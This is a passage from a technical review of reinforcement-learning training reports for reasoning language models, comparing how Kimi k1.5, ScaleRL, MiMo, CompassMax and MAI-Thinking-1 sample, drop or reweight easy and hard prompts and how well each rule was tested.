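Technical reports from companies that release reasoning models describe longer runs and larger datasets than most of the experiments above. But they often state a rule for handling very easy and very hard prompts without showing whether it helped.

### Favouring hard prompts in Kimi k1.5

Moonshot AI's *Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes two ways to direct training towards hard problems. Prioritised sampling tracks each problem's success rate and draws problems in proportion to 1 minus that rate. Curriculum sampling starts with easier tasks and moves on to harder ones.

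The Kimi Team write that reinforcement learning already samples fairly well because more difficult problems give larger gradients. In their own algorithm, this holds only down to a pass rate of 0.5. Apart from a regularisation term and a length reward, the algorithm has the same effective weight as Dr. GRPO, and that weight shrinks as the pass rate falls below 0.5. Prioritised sampling changes the weight to the α = 2 rule that Decugis and colleagues later tested, so the team were in effect training for pass@2.

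Taken literally, the rule never again draws a problem with a recorded success rate of 1. The Kimi Team say that prioritised sampling speeds up learning and improves performance, but they did not test this in their ablation studies. In the closest independent test, by Kong and colleagues, the rule scored 0.6 points higher than random sampling.

The Kimi Team tested a curriculum that used the full mix of problems for 24 iterations and then only hard ones. Accuracy rose above that of a run with uniform sampling throughout. Their plot ends at around iteration 40, which may be too early to show the forgetting that Nguyen and colleagues observed in long training on hard problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open project with a 32-billion-parameter model, followed a similar plan. Its developers trained on all their data for 1,100 steps and then on 13,000 problems that the model often failed, according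 to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's R1 model.

### Dropping easy prompts in ScaleRL

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training choices and combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. One of its rules, no-positive-resampling, permanently removes a prompt once its measured pass rate reaches 0.9. The reasoning is that a prompt that has become easy usually stays easy, so further rollouts on it waste compute.

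To compare choices, they fitted each run's results to a curve:

pass rate after compute C = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The pass rates come from 16 answers to each of 1,000 held-out problems in the same maths collection as the training set.

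Khatri and colleagues tested dropping easy prompts on an 8-billion-parameter model, with 48 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt in each step. Each run at this stage used 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. The run that dropped easy prompts had a higher fitted performance ceiling than the run that kept sampling all prompts equally. In their abstract, however, they list the curriculum among the details that mainly affect efficiency and do not materially change the ceiling.

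In their longer tests, Khatri and colleagues started from the full ScaleRL recipe, reversed one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. The key to the resulting curves lists seven variants, none of which brings back the easy prompts, so the evidence for the rule of dropping them comes from the shorter test. In that test, one pass through the data took about 1,500 GPU-hours, and the rule had no effect until the second pass. The model was evaluated every 100 steps, so the performance ceiling was fitted to roughly 15 measurements. Three repeats of the full recipe gave ceilings within 0.015 of one another, and Khatri and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.02 as noise. The noise margin could be wider for the shorter and less stable runs.

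The rule also removes some prompts by mistake. After the first pass, each prompt has only 16 rollouts, so 15 successes are enough to remove it. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.8 has a 14 per cent chance of reaching 15.

If the model had seriously forgotten how to solve easy problems, its average pass rate on the held-out set would probably have fallen, because that set was a random sample that included easy problems. But the model could have lost coverage without lowering that average. Khatri and colleagues later trained an 8-billion-parameter model with the full ScaleRL recipe for 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours, and training remained stable. So training can stay stable over a long run when easy prompts are permanently dropped, at least with ScaleRL's other safeguards.

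### GRPO and Dr. GRPO weights at larger scale

In the same study, Khatri and colleagues tested the multiplier itself by comparing three versions of the advantage: GRPO's, Dr. GRPO's, and one that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Dividing by a batch-wide value keeps the same relative weights as Dr. GRPO, so only GRPO's version weights prompts differently. All three performed similarly. In the 16,000-hour tests, ScaleRL with GRPO's normalisation again reached a ceiling within 0.02 of the standard recipe's. These results fit the earlier calculation that small groups bring GRPO's weights close to Dr. GRPO's, though they cover only average accuracy.

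The way an algorithm averages its loss can also weight prompts by difficulty. If every token in the batch counts equally, prompts with long answers get more weight, and hard prompts tend to have long answers. Averaging within each prompt first removes this extra weight. Khatri and colleagues found that this method gave the highest performance ceiling of the three they tried.

### Keeping some easy prompts in MiMo

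In *MiMo* (2025), the LLM-Core team at the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi report trouble after removing easy problems. They were training a 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 maths and 30,000 programming problems. An earlier version of the model had already attempted each maths problem 16 times, and the team had removed those it solved more than 90 per cent of the time, about half of the maths problems.

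The Xiaomi team used dynamic sampling during training. As the model improved, it got every attempt right on more of the problems, so filling a batch took more rollouts. Removing these solved problems altogether would have fixed this, but the team write that it caused "significant instability in policy updates". They instead moved solved problems into a separate pool and drew from it with a probability of 10 per cent. They say this stabilised the updates and made sampling more efficient.

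They support the claim of instability with only one sentence about preliminary studies, and give no curve, score or number of runs. They also give no measurements for the pool. They do plot results for one of their methods for hard prompts, which gives partial credit on programming problems based on the difficulty of the tests a solution passes.

The pool gives easy problems no more weight than uniform sampling would. If the model has solved 40 per cent of the problems, uniform sampling would draw them 40 per cent of the time, and the pool reduces this to 10 per cent.

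Since the Xiaomi team used no KL penalty, a solved problem can affect training only when the model fails it again. Such failures are common if the model first solved the problem by luck. The pool therefore brings back both problems that only looked solved and problems the model has since forgotten. Training on either kind could counter interference from harder problems, but the report does not test this explanation.

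### Comparing ScaleRL and MiMo

The two reports seem to disagree about whether to remove easy problems permanently, but the conditions differed in several ways.

| | ScaleRL test | MiMo |
|---|---|---|
| Problems removed | Measured pass rate of 0.9 or more | Every rollout correct |
| Training set | About 52,000 maths problems | 130,000 maths and programming problems, with many easy ones already removed |
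| Zero-variance groups | Not replaced | Replaced until the batch is full |
| Updates per batch | 1 | 16 |
| Length of test | About 2.5 passes through the data | Not stated |
| Measure | Average pass rate on held-out problems | Stability of updates, without figures |

The thresholds do not explain the disagreement. ScaleRL removes every problem that the Xiaomi team tried removing and more, so it should have been less stable.

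The two runs' batch rules better explain their different results from dropping solved prompts. In the ScaleRL test, each step drew a fixed 48 prompts, so each solved prompt displaced one that could have produced a gradient. If 40 per cent of the prompts gave no signal, only about 29 informative groups remained, and dropping solved prompts raised that number. This may account for much of the benefit, since Khatri and colleagues also found a higher performance ceiling with a batch size of 2,048 (0.645) than with 768 (0.610). MiMo's batches were already full of informative groups, so removing solved problems saved rollouts but added no signal. It also removed the occasional failures on those problems that could correct forgetting.

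The datasets may matter too. The Xiaomi team had filtered out many easy problems in advance, so the model had probably only recently learned most of the problems that became fully solved. Removing them would stop it from practicing its newest skills. By contrast, many of the prompts that ScaleRL dropped after one pass had probably been easy from the start.

The instability in MiMo may also have come from answers reaching the length limit. Khatri and colleagues found that training usually broke down when 10 to 15 per cent of answers did so. Removing easy problems leaves those with longer answers, which are more likely to reach the limit. Removing solved problems also does not always cause a collapse. Zhang and colleagues describe two other projects, Skywork-OR1 and SRPO, whose developers dropped problems the model had answered correctly on every attempt in the previous pass.

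The reports therefore do not directly contradict each other. Adding a 10 per cent pool of solved problems to ScaleRL, with everything else unchanged, would show whether the pool helps.

### Reducing zero-variance groups in CompassMax

The e-commerce company Shopee tried to make zero-variance groups rarer instead of discarding them. In *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), published in December, its LLM team describe training CompassMax-V3-Thinking. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and it has hundreds of billions of parameters in total. The team considered rollouts from such a large model too expensive to throw away, and took four steps:

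1. They removed problems that smaller models consistently solved.
2. They increased the number of rollouts per prompt, which they say cut the zero-variance rate by 17 per cent.
3. They added penalties for length and repetition, so that answers in an all-wrong group could receive different rewards.
4. They altered the advantages in the roughly 5 per cent of groups that still had zero variance, so that these groups also affected the update.

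Larger groups almost always reduce the zero-variance rate, but they do not necessarily use compute better. At the Big-Math pass rates, 6,400 rollouts would produce gradients for about 450 prompts in groups of 8 but only about 83 in groups of 64, though each gradient from the larger groups would be less noisy. With the penalties, a gradient from an all-wrong group can teach the model to write shorter wrong answers without bringing it closer to a correct one. The Shopee team reports the zero-variance rate and the size of the advantages for these steps, but not how much each step improved accuracy.

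The team trained first on maths, programming and instruction following, then added e-commerce, tool use and general questions. To prevent forgetting in the second phase, they kept only the medium and hard problems from the first. MiMo's approach was the opposite, but Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that medium-difficulty problems can prevent much of the forgetting.

### A pass-rate window in MAI-Thinking-1

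Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026) filtered prompts by pass rate in two stages. The model has about a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for each token, and its developers trained it using a modified GRPO with 128 rollouts per prompt. They first generated 16 rollouts and continued only if the pass rate was between 0.05 and 0.8, which means 1 to 12 correct answers. They then generated the other 112 and trained on the prompt only if the overall pass rate was between 0.1 and 0.8.

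The early check avoids most of the rollouts that extreme prompts would otherwise use. At p = 0.01, 85 per cent of visits end after 16 rollouts. The check works less well at p = 0.05, where more than half of visits continue to all 128 rollouts and nearly all of these visits then fail the second check.

Prompts with pass rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 get shares of about 23, 77 and 0 per cent under the two checks and GRPO's normalisation. The rule therefore favours hard prompts but excludes the hardest. Microsoft AI explain that groups with almost uniform results provide little signal, which is a reason to exclude both extremes but doesn't explain the asymmetric limits. Groups with pass rates of 0.15 and 0.85 have the same reward variance, yet only the group at 0.15 counts. The description of the rule includes no comparison with other limits.

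This rule excludes prompts only temporarily, unlike ScaleRL's. Checking a mastered prompt takes 16 rollouts, and the prompt returns to training if its pass rate has fallen far enough. This gives some of the protection that the Xiaomi team wanted from their pool.

Microsoft AI also made the length penalty depend on the pass rate. For most of the training, they subtracted

0.25 × pass rate × (answer length / maximum length)

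from the reward. An answer of maximum length therefore lost 0.20 at a pass rate of 0.8 but only 0.025 at 0.1. Easy problems thus taught the model to be concise, while hard problems left it room for long attempts. The developers dropped the penalty in the final stage, when they allowed answers of up to 128,000 tokens.

### Tested and untested rules

| Report | Hard prompts | Easy prompts | Published test of the rule |
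|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi k1.5*, January 2025 | Sampled more often | Sampled less often | Only of a switch to hard problems |
| *MiMo*, May 2025 | Partial credit in programming | Solved problems drawn 10% of the time | Of partial credit, not of the pool |
| Khatri and colleagues, October 2025 | Kept | Dropped for good at 0.9 | Yes, at up to 4,000 GPU-hours |
| *Each Prompt Matters*, December 2025 | More rollouts, altered advantages | Removed in advance if smaller models solve them | Of the zero-variance rate |
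| Microsoft AI, June 2026 | Skipped below 0.1 | Skipped above 0.8 | None with the rule |

The success of a released model is weak evidence about any one of these rules, because developers change many things at once. Microsoft AI, for example, also adjusted clipping to keep entropy near a target. When a run collapsed or a better base model became available, the company fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on correct answers saved from earlier training. This could restore skills the model had begun to lose, so the run's overall stability does not show that the pass-rate limits are safe by themselves.

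Little is known about how the leading laboratories weight easy and hard prompts, because the largest runs are the least documented. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI gave no details of how it trained its o1 models, and that it used more than ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for o3 as for o1. DeepSeek described its method for R1 but, according to Zhang and colleagues, did not release the training data or the detailed settings.
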